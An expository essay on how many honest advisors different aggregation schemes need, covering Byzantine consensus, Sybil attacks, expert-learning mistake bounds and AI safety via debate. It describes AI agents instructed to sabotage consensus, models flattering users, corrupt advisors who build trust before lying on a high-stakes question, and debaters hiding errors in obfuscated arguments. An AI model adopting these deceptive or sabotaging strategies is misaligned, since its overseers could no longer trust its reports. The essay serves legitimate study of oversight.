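# How many advisors must be honest? Corruption assumptions from one honest advisor to an honest majority

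## What an honesty assumption says, and the kinds of fault it must cover

People who cannot settle a question alone often ask several advisors and combine the answers. Courts use juries, and sports federations average the scores of several judges. AI companies pay people to choose the better of two responses, and also have AI models grade one another's work. Researchers in distributed computing, cryptography, statistics and machine learning have studied how far a decision-maker can trust the combined answer when some advisors are careless, mistaken or secretly working for someone else.

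An advisor is any person, model or machine whose report goes into the decision, and the pool is the set of all N advisors. An honest advisor follows the procedure and reports what it believes, while a corrupt one may report anything, including whatever does the most harm. The decision-maker usually cannot tell them apart, so any method of combining reports depends on an honesty assumption, which is a stated lower limit on how many advisors are honest or on how good they are. If the pool meets this limit, a theorem or an argument guarantees something about the result. Below the limit, the guarantee no longer applies, though the method may still work by luck.

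### Four assumptions about nine advisors

Imagine nine advisors who each answer yes or no to one question, such as whether a program is free of security holes.

The weakest assumption is that at least one of the nine advisors is honest, so up to eight may be corrupt. Counting votes is useless in that case because the eight can outvote the honest advisor, who has to prevail some other way, for instance by pointing to the faulty line of code. An honest majority means at least five honest advisors and at most four corrupt ones. If the honest advisors are also right, a simple majority vote gives the right answer. The third assumption is that fewer than one third are corrupt. Three of nine is exactly one third, so the pool can tolerate only two corrupt advisors. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states the general condition as N ≥ 3B + 1, where N is the total number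 of participants and B is the number of corrupt ones. Tolerating two corrupt participants therefore requires a pool of at least seven, and tolerating three requires at least ten.

Five honest advisors can carry a vote if one trusted person counts it and hears a single answer from each advisor. Without extra tools such as unforgeable signatures, seven are needed when the advisors have to reach agreement among themselves by sending messages, because a corrupt one can tell half its colleagues yes and the other half no. Computer scientists call arbitrary behaviour of this sort a Byzantine fault. *The threshold adversary* (2019), a post on the distributed computing research blog Decentralized Thoughts, lists the same three limits on corruption (all but one, under half, under a third) as the typical ones. The first is also called "anytrust".

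The fourth assumption, competence above chance, requires each advisor to be right more often than a coin toss and their mistakes to be largely independent. It does not specify how many advisors may be corrupt. Nine independent advisors who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 73% of the time, rising to 90% if each is right 70% of the time. The mathematics goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 and does not account for malice. If two of the nine are liars who always vote for the wrong answer and the other seven are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 42% of the time, less often than any one of the seven alone.

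### Counting the people who must behave

The shorthand k-of-N means that a guarantee holds if at least k of the N advisors are honest, so the three counting assumptions become 1-of-9, 5-of-9 and 7-of-9. The assumption is weaker when k is smaller. Vitalik Buterin uses similar notation in his essay collection *Proof of Stake* to classify blockchains (ledgers that many computers keep jointly) and the services that run on them. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. He defines trust as "the use of any assumptions about the behavior of other people" and asks how many people must behave as expected, out of how many, what motives they would need, and how badly the system fails if they do not.

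The first two questions give his categories. A 1 of 1 system depends entirely on a single operator. N of N is worse, since the system fails if anyone misbehaves. Blockchains themselves are N/2 of N, meaning a majority must be honest. "Few of N" needs a small fixed number of honest participants, however large the pool, and 1 of N needs only one. 0 of N needs none, because users check the result themselves.

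Buterin argues that 1 of N is much closer to 0 of N than to a majority requirement. Simple arithmetic partly supports this. The table shows the probability that each assumption holds in the pool of nine if all advisors are independently honest with the same probability.

| Assumption | Corrupt advisors allowed | Chance it holds if each is honest with probability 0.5 | Chance it holds if each is honest with probability 0.9 |
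|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-9 | 8 | 99.8% | all but one in a billion |
| 5-of-9 | 4 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 7-of-9 | 2 | 9% | 94.7% |
| 9-of-9 | 0 | 0.2% | 38.7% |

His own reason is that a user whose operator disappears or turns bad can switch to another one. That helps only users who can tell that their operator has turned bad. His examples of 1 of N include systems with fraud proofs, in which any single observer can publish evidence that an entry is invalid and everybody else can verify it. If one honest advisor just answers "no" and eight corrupt ones just answer "yes", the decision-maker has no such evidence. So a 1-of-9 assumption is very easy to satisfy, but it is worth very little when the decision-maker has nothing to check.

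### The ladder of faults

A k-of-N statement does not specify what the other advisors do. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) ranks the classic types of fault from mildest to most severe. A participant may crash and stop for good, lose some of its messages without knowing it, or be Byzantine and do anything. Each type includes the milder ones. Human and AI advisors also fail in ways that fall between silence and sabotage, so a ranking of their faults needs more categories.

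| Fault | A person | An AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | A rater leaves the batch unfinished | A model times out or refuses to answer |
| Random noise | An expert's judgement wavers from day to day | A model gives a different verdict on a rerun |
| Carelessness | A rater picks the left-hand response unread | A model answers from the first page of a long file |
| Systematic bias | A rater favours the longer response | A model repeats a misconception from its training data |
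| Self-interested reporting | A judge takes a bribe | A model that learned from users' approval flatters them |
| Coordinated attack | Several raters agree on false answers | Several agents under one attacker's control vote together |

The number of faults a pool can survive depends on the kind of fault. Suppose nine computers keep identical copies of a record, and messages between them arrive within a known time. According to a table from Decentralized Thoughts (2021), they can survive eight crashes, but only four members that lose messages. They can survive four Byzantine members if each computer signs its messages under a key that the others know, and two if it does not. Without the time limit on messages, they can survive only four crashes, because the working computers cannot tell a crashed computer from a slow one. For mixtures of the two, one common requirement is n > 3f + 2k, with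 f Byzantine members and k crashed ones. Abraham reads this as counting each Byzantine member as 3 and each crashed one as 2, with a total of at most n − 1. For nine members the limit is 8, which allows two Byzantine members and one crash.

A rule that handles one kind of fault can fail completely against a more serious kind. If advisors can fail only by staying silent, the decision-maker can safely act on the first answer to arrive, even if the other eight advisors never reply. That rule fails if a single liar replies first. Averaging reduces noise, since the mean of nine independent estimates has a third of the spread of a single one, but if all nine estimates are ten units too high, their mean is too. A decision-maker can measure a constant bias on questions with known answers and subtract it. This correction doesn't work against a bribed advisor, who can answer the test questions correctly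 and lie only on the question the bribe was for.

Selfish advisors need a separate category because incentives can change their behavior, which is not true of saboteurs. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues make this distinction in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, where BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Buterin calculates how small a bribe a rational voter might accept. Suppose a bad decision costs each of 1,000 voters an amount D, and p is the chance that one vote changes the result. A voter gains by taking any bribe above D × p, their own expected loss, although the expected loss to the whole group is 1,000 × D × p. If D is $100 and p is 1%, a bribe of just over $1 buys a vote that costs the group $1,000 on average. Adding voters is not a simple protection against bribery, because p tends to fall as the pool grows. Buterin admits that bribery has been much rarer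 than this reasoning predicts. He attributes this to community spirit, concentrated holdings and immature financial markets, but expects community spirit to fade and the markets to mature.

Anand and Pappas tested a filtering rule against the most severe kind of fault. They had 15 honest copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while other copies, instructed to sabotage the group, pushed some honest copies toward high numbers and others toward low ones. With two saboteurs, only one run in ten ended in agreement at the standard setting. Even with no saboteurs, only seven in ten did. When they added a filter that discards the B lowest and B highest numbers before an honest agent sees them, all ten runs succeeded. In the main experiment, the filter kept working even beyond the one-third bound. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the attack,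 because saboteurs who push toward the extremes propose exactly the numbers that the filter removes. The saboteurs had not been told about the filter, and Anand and Pappas warn that a subtler attacker could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

### Honest advisors who are wrong

An honest advisor follows the procedure and reports what it believes, but that belief may be false. Suppose nine advisors vote, the honest ones are each right 90% of the time, independently, and the corrupt ones always vote for the wrong answer. With four corrupt advisors, the majority is right only if all five honest ones are, which happens 59% of the time. With two corrupt advisors, only five of the seven honest ones need to be right, and the majority is right 97% of the time. A bare honest majority is therefore weak protection on hard questions. Some theorems avoid this problem by assuming a perfect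 advisor, one that is never wrong, which is a much stronger assumption than honesty.

The word "correct" can hide the difference between being honest and being right. In research on Byzantine faults, a "correct" participant is one that obeys the protocol, and Douceur remarks in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that "honest" and "deceptive" might be better words. Guo and Kong separate honesty from accuracy in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (2025), where truthful experts report a private signal that may be misleading, while adversarial experts know the true answer, see the others' reports and collude.

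Truthful experts can also go wrong together. Guo and Kong give the example of weather forecasters who use the same type of instrument, so their errors are correlated to a degree that depends on where and when they take their readings. This is a common-cause failure, and it invalidates the low failure probability calculated for 1-of-9. If nine advisors are copies of one model from one company, and the whole set is sound with probability 0.9, the chance that none is sound is one in ten, compared with one in a billion if they failed independently.

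Sharing advisors sometimes helps, though. *Trust-efficient design*, from the developers of Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, considers a system in which one group keeps data available and another validates computations. This system depends on two assumptions and fails if either is false, whereas having one group do both jobs requires only one assumption. If each group is independently sound with probability 0.9, the system survives 81% of the time with two groups and 90% with one.

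### Corruption that moves

A guarantee against four corrupt advisors also depends on when the attacker chooses the four. Abraham calls an attacker static if it chooses before the procedure starts, and adaptive if it can choose based on what happens during the procedure. Suppose two of the nine advisors are corrupt from the start and the decision-maker draws three at random to vote. Both corrupt advisors will be on the panel, and therefore control it, in one draw out of twelve. An adaptive attacker who can corrupt any two advisors can wait for the draw, corrupt two of the three panel members, and control the panel every time.

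Abraham also describes mobile corruption, in which the attacker can release some participants and take over others. Even if at most two advisors are corrupt at once, all nine may have lied after five questions, so an advisor's past performance is a poor guide to whether it is honest now.

### Wrong answers and stalls

A pool can also fail by stalling, which means giving no answer. Buterin separates safety failures, in which something happens that the system should have prevented, from liveness failures such as stalls, in which users temporarily cannot do what they want.

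Protection against wrong answers trades off against protection against stalls. Suppose the decision-maker releases the program only if at least q of the nine advisors call it safe, and the honest advisors are right. It then takes q corrupt advisors to push through an unsafe program and 10 − q to block a safe one. At q = 5, both numbers are five. At q = 9, one honest advisor can prevent any unsafe release, but one corrupt advisor can block every release indefinitely, so the honesty assumption is 1-of-9 against wrong answers and 9-of-9 against stalls. Threshold Network's *Mainnet Trust Model Foundation* states two separate assumptions for this reason. In its example, 32 computers jointly guard encrypted data. At least 16 must be online and responsive for anyone to retrieve the data, and a second threshold applies to the computers' honesty.

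Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that AI agents usually failed by stalling. They ran a similar number game with eight honest agents and one to four saboteurs, with 25 runs for each setting and at most 50 rounds per run. Most failed runs timed out, even with one saboteur in a group of nine, and agreement on an invalid result was rare. This is partly because the saboteurs' instructions counted a missed deadline as a win, which gave them little reason to steer the group toward a false value. The models were also small, and in separate runs with no saboteur, the better of the two reached valid agreement only 67% of the time.

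Procedures with a leader are especially easy to delay, because several corrupt leaders in a row can each waste a round. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, remove the leader and combine the evaluators' scores by a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the scores, but their method needs an honest majority of evaluators.

### Pools that anyone can join

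The counts so far hold only if nine names belong to nine different advisors. Douceur called it a Sybil attack when one participant forges several identities. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, newcomers can prove they are distinct only by together doing something that one participant could not do alone, such as solving many puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass this test for ρ identities. If identities are tested one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resources to create an unlimited number of fake ones. Letting existing members vouch for new ones does not help once there are enough attackers to supply the required endorsements.

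According to Douceur, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty participants if each participant can present g identities. In the pool of nine, one attacker with three accounts breaks the one-third bound, and one with five accounts holds the majority. The 1-of-N assumption still holds as long as the pool includes one honest advisor, although the decision-maker must listen to all the fake ones to find it. Such attacks take little effort, because a rater can open several accounts and one operator can run the same AI model under nine names.

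According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only certification by a trusted authority could eliminate the attack entirely, but in practice somebody has to verify each identity by hand or in person and also catch lost and stolen ones. Blockchains that are open to all count a scarce resource instead of identities. According to Decentralized Thoughts, Bitcoin relies on honest participants controlling more computing power than any cooperating group of attackers, and other systems apply a one-third limit to holdings of coins. This approach is awkward for a pool of advisors, because owning processors or coins is poor evidence of sound judgement about a security hole.

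## One perfect advisor: the halving algorithm and its mistake bounds

Suppose nine advisors answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and the decision-maker learns the right answer after each one. If one advisor is never wrong, the halving algorithm limits the decision-maker to three mistakes, however long the series runs. The decision-maker doesn't need to know beforehand which advisor is perfect. The limit holds even if the other eight collude, although eight liars would defeat one honest advisor in a simple majority vote.

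### The algorithm and its proof

The procedure is the halving algorithm. Littlestone (1988) named it in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* and credited the idea to earlier work by Barzdin and Freivald, Mitchell, and Angluin. In the paper, a program chooses among candidate rules, but advisors can take the place of the rules.

1. Put all N advisors on a list.
2. For each question, follow the majority of the advisors on the list. A tie can go either way.
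3. When the right answer comes out, strike off every advisor who was wrong, and go on to the next question.

When the majority is wrong, at least half of the advisors on the list gave the wrong answer, and the algorithm removes them all. Each mistake therefore at least halves the list, so after M mistakes at most N/2^M advisors remain. The algorithm never removes the perfect advisor, so N/2^M is at least 1, and therefore M ≤ log₂ N.

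For nine advisors, log₂ N is about 3.17, so the algorithm makes at most 3 mistakes. In the worst case, five of the nine are wrong on some question and four remain. These four split two against two, the tie goes the wrong way, and two remain. The last two disagree, the tie goes the wrong way again, and only the perfect advisor remains. Without step 3 there would be no limit on mistakes, because eight advisors who always lie would win every vote.

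The bound does not depend on the number of questions, and it grows slowly with the number of advisors. With a million advisors, one of them perfect, the algorithm makes at most 19 mistakes. Forged identities are therefore a much smaller problem here than in a vote. An attacker who adds 1,000 fake accounts to the nine advisors raises the limit only from 3 mistakes to 9.

Abernethy and Shang (2013), in *Course Overview and Intro to Online Learning*, describe a case in which halving makes as many mistakes as the bound allows. The size of the pool is a power of two, exactly half of the remaining advisors are wrong on each question, and the algorithm breaks every tie the wrong way. Littlestone's adversary argument shows that other deterministic rules can also be forced to make this many mistakes. For example, suppose eight advisors answer three yes-or-no questions, and each gives a different one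 of the eight possible sequences of answers. An adversary can declare the opposite of each answer the rule gives, so the rule is wrong all three times even though one advisor is right every time.

Some pools of advisors cause fewer mistakes than the bound allows. In another of Littlestone's examples, translated into advisors, each advisor says yes to one question, different for each advisor, and no to all the others. The majority says no, and if that is wrong, only the advisor who said yes stays on the list, so the decision-maker makes at most one mistake. Randomness also helps a little. In their lecture notes, Mądry, Duc and Dudeanu (2012) replace the majority vote with the advice of one advisor drawn at random from the list, which lowers the expected number of mistakes to at most ln N, or 2.2 for nine advisors.

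### From one perfect advisor to a perfect majority

If K advisors are perfect, the list never shrinks below K names. The same argument gives N/2^M ≥ K, so the number of mistakes is at most log₂(N/K). Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) state this bound in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, and Abernethy and Shang set it as an exercise. For nine advisors, the bound is as follows.

| Perfect advisors (K) | log₂(9/K) | Mistakes allowed |
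|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.17 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0 |

So one formula covers both the assumption of one perfect advisor and the assumption of a perfect majority. With five perfect advisors, the majority is right from the first question, and the decision-maker doesn't need feedback or the advisors' track records. With fewer, the decision-maker has to learn from mistakes which advisors are perfect. Five advisors who are honest but not perfect do not guarantee the bound in the last row, since they can be wrong.

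### When nobody is perfect

The halving algorithm discards an advisor after a single error, even one who would be right on the other 999 of 1,000 questions. Littlestone and Warmuth point out that if every advisor errs at least once, the algorithm eventually discards them all.

An obvious repair is to put everyone back on the list and start again. Mądry and colleagues show that this makes at most (m + 1)(1 + log₂ N) − 1 mistakes, where m is the number of mistakes the best advisor makes over the whole series. But each restart discards everything the decision-maker has learned, so an advisor who has made one mistake gets the same vote as one who has lied throughout.

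Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm instead reduces an advisor's influence gradually. Every advisor starts with a weight of 1, and the decision-maker follows the answer with more total weight. Each advisor who was wrong then loses a fixed share of their weight. If they lose all of it, the algorithm is the same as halving. The 1994 journal version is the usual reference for the method.

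Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, works out the bound when a wrong advisor loses half its weight. The total weight starts at N. Whenever the decision-maker is wrong, the advisors who were wrong hold at least half the total, and they lose half of what they hold, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes it is at most N × (3/4)^M. The best advisor has been wrong m times and still has a weight of (1/2)^m, which cannot exceed the total:

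(1/2)^m ≤ N × (3/4)^M

Taking logarithms gives M ≤ (m + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3), or about 2.41(m + log₂ N). Suppose nine advisors answer 1,000 questions and the best of them is wrong on 10. The decision-maker is then wrong on at most 31, whatever the other eight advisors do, because 2.41 × (10 + 3.17) ≈ 31.7.

Charikar also gives a randomised version, in which the decision-maker follows one advisor drawn at random with probability proportional to its weight. The table compares the limits for nine advisors. The last column gives the limit on the expected number of mistakes for a version in which a wrong advisor loses a quarter of its weight.

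| Mistakes by the best advisor | Halving with restarts | Weighted majority | Randomised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 44 | 31 | 20 |
| 100 | 420 | 248 | 124 |

When one advisor is perfect, weighted majority does worse than halving because the liars lose their influence more slowly. It does better once the best advisor makes more than a few mistakes. But the factor of 2.41 makes its bound weak on hard questions. If the best advisor is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, the bound is worse than the expected result of tossing a coin.

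According to Mądry and colleagues, no deterministic rule can bring the factor below 2. Suppose one advisor always says yes, another always says no, and an adversary makes the rule wrong on all 1,000 questions. The two advisors make 1,000 mistakes between them, so the better one makes at most 500. Choosing at random avoids this problem if the adversary cannot predict the draw. It can bring the factor as close to 1 as the decision-maker likes, but a factor closer to 1 means more mistakes early on.

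Keeping records also helps when most advisors are honest. Suppose five of the nine advisors are wrong on ten questions each and the other four are corrupt. A plain majority vote can go wrong 50 times, since the four corrupt advisors need only one honest advisor to err, and the 50 errors may all fall on different questions. Littlestone and Warmuth show that with k good advisors, N/k replaces N in the bound, which limits weighted majority to 26 mistakes here. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) also uses online learning to protect members of an internet community who have to decide whom to trust. Its protocol lets the honest users do nearly as well as if they had excluded all the dishonest ones, even if most users are manipulators who coordinate.

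### What the guarantee takes for granted

These bounds compare the decision-maker with one advisor's record over the whole series. If nine advisors take turns being the only one who is right, the right answer is always in the pool, but over 900 questions each advisor is wrong 800 times, and with m = 800 the bound is worthless. The same problem arises with AI models if at least one model is right on almost every question, but not always the same one.

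Littlestone and Warmuth partly remedy this by modifying the algorithm to stop cutting an advisor's weight once it falls below a set fraction of the pool's average. An advisor who starts poorly but becomes reliable can then regain influence quickly. If the series divides into s stretches, each with its own best advisor, the number of mistakes is at most a constant times (s log N + m), where m is now the total number of mistakes these advisors make, each in its own stretch. The method works well if the best advisor changes a few times, but it doesn't work if the best advisor changes with every question.

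The bounds also require feedback after every round, which many real decisions do not provide. A company that releases a program finds out whether it was safe, but a company that blocks it may never learn whether the advisors who objected were right. Learning theorists call this setting apple tasting, because you have to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good.

With one perfect advisor among nine, the company could release a program whenever anyone still on the list calls it safe. It would never block a safe program, but each unsafe release might expose only one bad advisor, so it could release eight unsafe programs before only the perfect advisor remained. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that when the number of advisors N is at least the number of questions T, an adversary can force a number of mistakes that grows like √(T log N), even if one advisor is perfect. For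 1,000 advisors and 1,000 questions, that is roughly 100, up to a constant factor, whereas halving with full feedback makes at most 9 mistakes. A decision-maker who never learns the truth has no records to compare and needs some other way to check the answers.

Halving can also fail when the people being judged change what they present to get a favourable decision, as loan applicants might. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) constructs a case of this kind in which halving never stops making mistakes, even though one of the advisors is perfect.

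### The advisor that waits

All these bounds count mistakes equally, whether they concern a typing error or a reactor. Littlestone also notes that the theory cannot be used to predict how early the mistakes will come, because an adversary may choose the questions and their order. With nine advisors, the three mistakes the bound allows might fall on the first three questions, or on the three that matter most.

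Suppose one of the nine advisors is perfect and the other eight are corrupt. The eight answer truthfully on 999 questions about minor software updates, then all lie on question 1,000, which is about the control software of a power station. No advisor has made a mistake before then, so all nine are still on the list with weight 1, and the eight outvote the perfect advisor. The decision-maker has made one mistake in 1,000 questions, well within the limit. The eight could also spread their lies over three important questions. If ties go their way, five can lie on the first, two on the second and the last one on the third, causing a mistake each time.

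Ruling this out would take at least five perfect advisors. When a question matters more than all the earlier ones combined, assuming that one advisor is perfect gives the decision-maker no more protection than an ordinary vote.

Weighting mistakes by their cost does not solve the problem. Mądry and colleagues bound the total loss of a method that follows each advisor in proportion to its weight when possible losses vary between questions. Their bound includes the term ρ ln N / ε, where ρ is the largest possible loss on a single question and ε, which sets how fast weights change, is at most 1/2. For nine advisors, this term is at least 4.4ρ. If one advisor is perfect and each of 1,000 questions carries a possible loss of $100, the bound on total loss is about $440. If the last question instead carries a possible loss of $1 million, the bound rises to $4.4 million, about four times the total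 amount at stake.

The guarantee is therefore useful only if any single mistake is tolerable. *Low stakes alignment*, an essay on how to train AI systems to do what people want, states this assumption explicitly. A system may behave badly for a while on new kinds of input, but if it keeps learning and each decision matters little, it does little total harm while it adapts. The essay compares this reasoning to the bounds for learning from experts.

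A corrupt advisor can do more damage by choosing when to lie, even when all questions matter equally. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, study one honest expert, who is right with probability μ, and one malicious expert, who knows the truth and the current weights. The malicious expert lies when its weight is high. When its weight has dropped, it tells the truth and regains influence each time the honest expert errs. If μ is 0.9, following the honest expert alone would give an average loss of 10%. By the paper's formulas, the malicious expert can raise this to at least 11.5% if both start with equal weights and each error halves a weight, and it cannot raise the loss above 19%. An adaptive version of the algorithm removes the extra loss in the long run.

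Economists have studied the same behaviour as a problem of reputation. In Sobel (1985), *A Theory of Credibility*, an advisor whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by providing accurate and valuable information, and may eventually benefit from exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in *Intelligence Breakthroughs*, summarise the later literature as showing that exploitation typically follows a period of building trust and destroys that trust. Their model concerns a spy who may be secretly reading an opponent's messages. Acting on the messages would give the spy away, so the spy holds back at first. Each round in which the spy does not act makes the opponent less suspicious and more open, which makes acting more tempting. A long period without action is therefore some evidence that nobody is reading the messages, but a patient spy would also wait.

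In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asks when a government should use a resource such as double agents, given that each use risks revealing them. This implies, according to Axelrod, that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions about an opponent just when the stakes become large.

One precaution is to raise the stakes gradually. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find that stakes grow over time in their model of repeated advice when the potential conflict of interest is large. Starting small would expose an impatient liar while little is at stake, but an advisor who can see the stakes rising has a reason to wait. The decision-maker can then limit the damage only by keeping even the largest question small enough that a wrong answer is tolerable.

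## One honest debater: what AI safety via debate requires in theory

The halving algorithm works only if the decision-maker learns the right answer after each question. With advanced AI systems, there may be nobody to supply that answer, because the people in charge cannot judge the systems' answers unaided. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training such systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge who knows less than either. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. In k-of-N terms, the proposal aims at 1-of-2, meaning that one honest debater should be able to defeat a dishonest one, even on a question the judge could not answer alone.

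Both debaters see the question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides who said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains exactly what the other loses. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues think that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

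### How a debate narrows to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The debate leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches or the temperature in February. Each statement answers the one before it, so the debate follows a single path through the tree of all possible arguments, and a debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

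Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows why one path can be enough. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6. The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob points to a half where her count is wrong, Alice splits that half, and so on.

| Alice's claim | How she splits it | Where Bob points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 from 0 to 7, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
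| 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up on each line and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Bob can win against a false total whatever counts Alice gives, because if two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false. If she had said 6 and given true counts throughout, every choice Bob could make would have led to a number she was right about. The debate takes 4 rounds for numbers below 16 and 30 for numbers below about a billion.

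### What the complexity theorem proves

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem by replacing the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time. This means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, such as the square or cube. A program can test whether one number is prime in polynomial time, but counting all the primes below it by testing every smaller number takes longer than polynomial time, because each extra digit multiplies the work by about ten.

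The questions such a judge can decide depend on the help it gets. Alone, it can decide only those in the class P. With one advisor who gives it a solution to check, such as a timetable that has to satisfy a list of constraints, it can decide those in the class NP. With two opposed debaters, it can decide those in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes the count of primes and the question of who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly.

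In the proof, Alice can force a win if she has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on until the judge rules for her. Complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE question in this form. But the theorem assumes optimal play by debaters who have unlimited computing power and never miss the best statement. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE.

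The theorem shows that telling the truth is the winning strategy, without assuming that either debater is honest. Proponents hope that training will find that strategy. "One honest debater" is therefore shorthand for several conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

### Someone has to argue the true side

The rules allow both debaters to give the same answer. If they are copies of one model and share a misconception, the judge hears no objection to it. The zero-sum reward gives a debater a reason to disagree if it has a better answer, but it doesn't help when neither does. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges reward a debater that admits ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. People could notice if debaters admitted ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss a debater that should have admitted ignorance and didn't.

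The debater arguing for the truth also needs evidence to show the judge. Irving and colleagues remark that a debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. One honest "no" among nine advisors was worth so little for the same reason.

### The judge has to be right about the last step

A debate reduces the whole question to one small step, so a judge who gets that step wrong gets the outcome wrong. The liar can also influence which step that is. In a debate about the number of primes below 128, Alice could falsely count 91 as prime rather than 90, because 91 looks prime but is 7 × 13. A judge's error rate on randomly chosen steps would therefore understate the error rate in real debates.

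Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Bob's rebuttal may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The remedies Irving and colleagues suggest include a majority vote of several judges. This again relies on Condorcet's assumption that errors are largely independent, which fails when most judges share the same bias.

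The amount the judge must read is a smaller obstacle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate the judge has to inspect. In their protocol, Alice writes out every intermediate result of a computation, Bob points to one that he says does not follow, and the judge checks only that one. If the computation consists of logic gates that each combine two bits into one, the judge reads Bob's pointer, the output Alice claimed for that gate and the gate's two inputs. That is at most 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates and 43 bits for a trillion.

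More generally, they prove that for any question a debate can settle with a polynomial-time judge, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least about 20 bits. These results again assume all-powerful debaters and a judge who never misreads the few bits that decide the case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits the judge must read when debaters have limited computing power, or when the judge has to consult human values.

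### The honest debater has to find the flaw

In the count of primes, Bob could always tell which half was false, but Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that real debaters often can't. They ran debates with human debaters and judges and fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but one remained. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They named this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

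*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both she and Bob know that at least one of these subclaims is false, but neither can tell which. If one subclaim in ten is false at each of three levels, Bob will reach the error by guessing in one of every 1,000 debates on average.

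Bob might instead show the judge the quick test, but other questions may have no shortcut that a judge could follow. The judge also can't take Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long and correct argument. So Bob can be honest, know the right answer and still lose, which means the guarantee can fail even when the 1-of-2 assumption holds.

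### Writing the whole argument out

One reply is to limit how much computation the honest debater needs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. One debater, Alice, writes out her complete argument in steps that a human could judge, and the other, Bob, stops her when a step is wrong.

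These protocols also cover computations that involve chance. In the 2018 proposal, a liar could choose the random outcomes so that each looked plausible while the final result was wildly improbable. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol that prevents this. Alice gives a probability for each step, and each debater contributes a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. One honest contribution is enough to make the result random, so neither debater can choose the outcome.

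If Bob disputes one of Alice's probabilities, the judge estimates it by sampling, and each sample may require a human judgement. The number of samples depends on how sensitive the final result is to small errors, and does not grow with the length of the argument. But when the sensitivity parameter K is 1, the constants in the protocol lead to millions of samples.

The main drawback is the length of the argument. A system that writes software would have to document every piece of its code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument in steps that humans can judge may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. The obvious way to shorten the argument is to split it into subclaims and explore only one path, but this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

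### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how probable he thinks each answer is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
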